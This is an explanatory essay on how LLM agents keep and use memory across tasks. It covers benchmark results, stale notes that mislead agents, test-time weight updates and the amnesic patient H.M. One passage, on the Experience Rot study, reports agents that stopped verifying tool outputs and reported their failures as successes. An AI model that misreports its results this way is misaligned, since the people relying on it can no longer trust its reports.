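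A system that scores 0.2 when it starts afresh and 0.4 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of $0.2/0.8$, or 25%. These are results for two of the five models:

| Model | How the system keeps its experience | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the context | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which compacts the history | 23.9% | $39 |
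| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that the model writes | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the context | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, which compacts the history | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which updates a playbook after each task | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes that the model writes | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true in most comparisons, but Mem0 tied with the full history, and a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better with notes. Each series also has only tens of tasks, so most of the history can usually fit in the context, and a summary can only lose information. After six months at the plant, when the full history no longer fits, notes might work better than the part that still does.

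A gain of 25% is lower than the benchmark's designers would like, but no system could reach 100%, because none can benefit from experience on its first task. A system that needed ten of the 40 database questions to learn the labels could gain at most about 75%. The researchers didn't test people, so we can't tell how far behind them the models are. But the agents clearly failed in some ways. They held on to early mistakes after feedback had shown them to be wrong, and they learned almost nothing in the series on disease outbreaks, apparently because coincidences in the data misled them. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

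The design of a series of tasks affects what it can measure. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which the solution to an early task is useful in a later one, and compared them with ordinary series. The ordinary series barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, and in them memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. We would expect this if most tasks in an ordinary series have little to do with each other, because old notes would then rarely help but could still distract the agent.

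Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found similar interference when agents repaired code. An instruction learned from one family of bugs could make agents worse at repairing others. When the agent retrieved only notes from the same family as the bug being repaired, its average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. So old and new notes still compete for a place in the prompt, even though they don't overwrite each other as weights can.

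### When the facts change

Suppose that in March the plant replaces its temperature sensors with ones that report Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. An agent with three months of notes about normal temperatures may do worse than one that started yesterday.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simple simulation. An agent had to choose a tool for each task, and the same choices kept working until a hidden change made different tools correct. After the change, an agent without memory succeeded in 31% of tasks, while an agent with append-only memory, which adds new records and never removes old ones, succeeded in 21%. In a second version, in which the agent's choices ran real programs on real files, the figures were 30% and 20%.

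Keeping only the latest success for each kind of task didn't help. The agent kept trying the old tool, and since failures didn't count as successes, nothing replaced the outdated record. TEPA, the method that the paper proposes, counts the successes $s$ and failures $f$ of each memory and estimates the chance that it is still valid:

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

After eight successes and no failures, $q$ is 0.9. TEPA stops using a memory when $q$ falls below 0.3, which would take 21 failures here. It therefore also drops a memory when fewer than about a third of its recent results are successes. With this rule the agent succeeded in 95% of tasks after the change. Dropped memories go to an archive, so the agent can use them again if the old conditions return.

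The paper also gives a condition for when append-only memory is worse than none. Let $\xi$ be the chance that an outdated memory turns up, $\eta$ the chance that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the benefit from memories that are still correct. Memory does harm if

$$\xi\eta > b$$

If an agent retrieves an outdated note on half of its tasks and follows it in 40% of those cases, its success rate falls by 20 percentage points, and its other notes have to make up for that loss.

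A fixed program made the choices in these simulations, so they show what happens when an agent relies on its records, but not how much language models rely on theirs. Zhou and colleagues tested a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions about facts that had been revised. It got 58% right with append-only memory and 89% with TEPA, but also 89% when each new fact replaced the old one. TEPA scored only 4% on questions that required several facts.

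Other experiments confirm that outdated notes mislead real models. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two versions of a prompt. Both contained the current answer and explained which statements were newer, but one added an unrelated statement and the other added an outdated answer. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly with the unrelated statement, but only 33 with the outdated answer. The newer Qwen3 fell from 74 to 65, so better models may largely overcome the problem.

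*Experience Rot* (2026) found a different cause in six models. Agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results. When the tool changed without warning and its documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience and reported their failures as successes. Labelling notes with version numbers didn't reliably help. Checking the stored result did, though it required extra calls to the model. At the plant, this would mean comparing a new temperature reading with a second thermometer now and then, even after hundreds of successful repairs.

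These experiments all involve a change designed to make memory harmful, and memory is much more useful in more ordinary work. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of tasks, and every model did better with every kind of memory than without any. Adding a separate memory system to the notes already built into the harness helped less reliably, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

Overwriting old records can also discard information that an agent still needs. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting for facts that people revise, such as addresses and schedules. But *AMBER* (2026) found that web agents with overwritten memory forgot which actions the website had already rejected. They repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that kept every record. A technician needs both kinds of memory, because she should use the new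 temperature scale but still remember that readings from before March are in Celsius.

### Weights that change during use

Google researchers' Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model and lets the small network keep learning while the model runs. When something surprising appears in the text, the small network adjusts its own weights to predict the same thing better next time, while the larger model's weights don't change. Because the small network has a fixed size, it can process a very long text without storing every token, but it has to compress what it reads and may lose details.

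*Nested Learning* (2025) extends this idea. Between the context, which changes with every token, and the fixed weights, it adds blocks of weights that change at intermediate speeds. If block $\ell$ updates once every $C_\ell$ tokens, the rule in simplified form is

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta \sum_{\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L \qquad \text{after every } C_\ell \text{ tokens}$$

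where $\theta_\ell$ is the block's weights, $L$ is the error that training reduces, $\nabla$ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. At the plant, a fast block might adapt to this morning's readings, a slower one to the habits of line 3, and a very slow one to repair work in general. When a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still retain it.

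A model built this way, called Hope, did better than comparable models on tests of continual learning and long texts, and remained competitive on general language tasks. These models were far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear whether the benefit would hold at that scale. The paper also treats forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity. Any network of fixed size must lose some old information to store new information, so different speeds can determine what it forgets but can't prevent it from forgetting.

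In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that updated its weights during use with one that learned only in its context. On one adversarial task, the agent that updated its weights transferred more to new situations and forgot less, contrary to the usual expectation that changing the weights causes more forgetting. One task is too little to show which approach works better in general. *Continual Learning Bench* can't show this either, because none of the systems tested there changed their weights.

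Some researchers expect agents to need a combination of notes and learning. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by 24 specialists, argues that agents need modular memory. For example, a plant could keep rules and recent events in notes, where people can correct them, and use an adapter for skills like recognising the sound of a bearing. A good test of such a system would have to check more than recall. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* proposes testing whether a system can combine new facts with old ones, give up outdated beliefs and recognise what it still doesn't know.

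Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning in a satisfying way in 2026. With the year almost over, there is little evidence that this has happened, and developers still release language models with mostly fixed weights. The closest thing to it in wide use may be frequent retraining. In 2025 the company Cursor described how it updates its code-completion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accept. But all users share the same weights, so the model can't learn the habits of one particular office or plant.

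### The patient H.M.

The case of Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M., shows what intelligence can look like without lasting memory. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville treated his severe epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, while the outer layer of the brain learns more gradually. After the operation, Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events.

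His IQ did not fall after the operation. It had been 104, and it was 112 when the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in 1955. He told her that it was March 1953 and that he was 27. He could hold a conversation and solve problems, and he once kept a three-digit number in mind for about 15 minutes by constantly rehearsing it. When something distracted him, he forgot both the number and that anyone had asked him to remember it.

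H.M. is good evidence that someone can reason well without storing new events. But he had already learned normally for 27 years, and he kept his language, his general knowledge and most memories of his early life. An intelligence test also takes only an hour or two and supplies all the necessary information. His score therefore doesn't show that a mind could become intelligent without lasting learning. A language model is similar because it acquired its abilities in training and then mostly stopped learning.

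In other ways H.M. and a language model are nearly opposites. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes each day for three days, although each day he thought he had never done the task before. Practice had permanently changed something in his brain, so his equivalent of weights was not fixed. A language model with a file of notes can state what happened on Monday, which H.M. could not do, but doing a thousand repairs doesn't improve its skill unless someone finds a way to write the improvement down.

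H.M. also learned a few facts over the years. He could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved to after the operation. He could also answer "polio" to a crossword clue about the Salk vaccine, which came into use in 1955. He could probably learn this because he already knew about the disease. Slow learning can apparently attach some new facts to old knowledge even when fast memory is missing.

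His life was far more limited than his IQ would suggest. He never lived independently again and did only simple, supervised work. Still, it would be strange to call him unintelligent, which supports David Duffy's view that such memory loss doesn't rule out general intelligence.

A model with a good harness has an advantage over H.M., who would have had to remember that he owned a notebook to benefit from it. The harness can put the relevant notes into every prompt without the model having to search for them.
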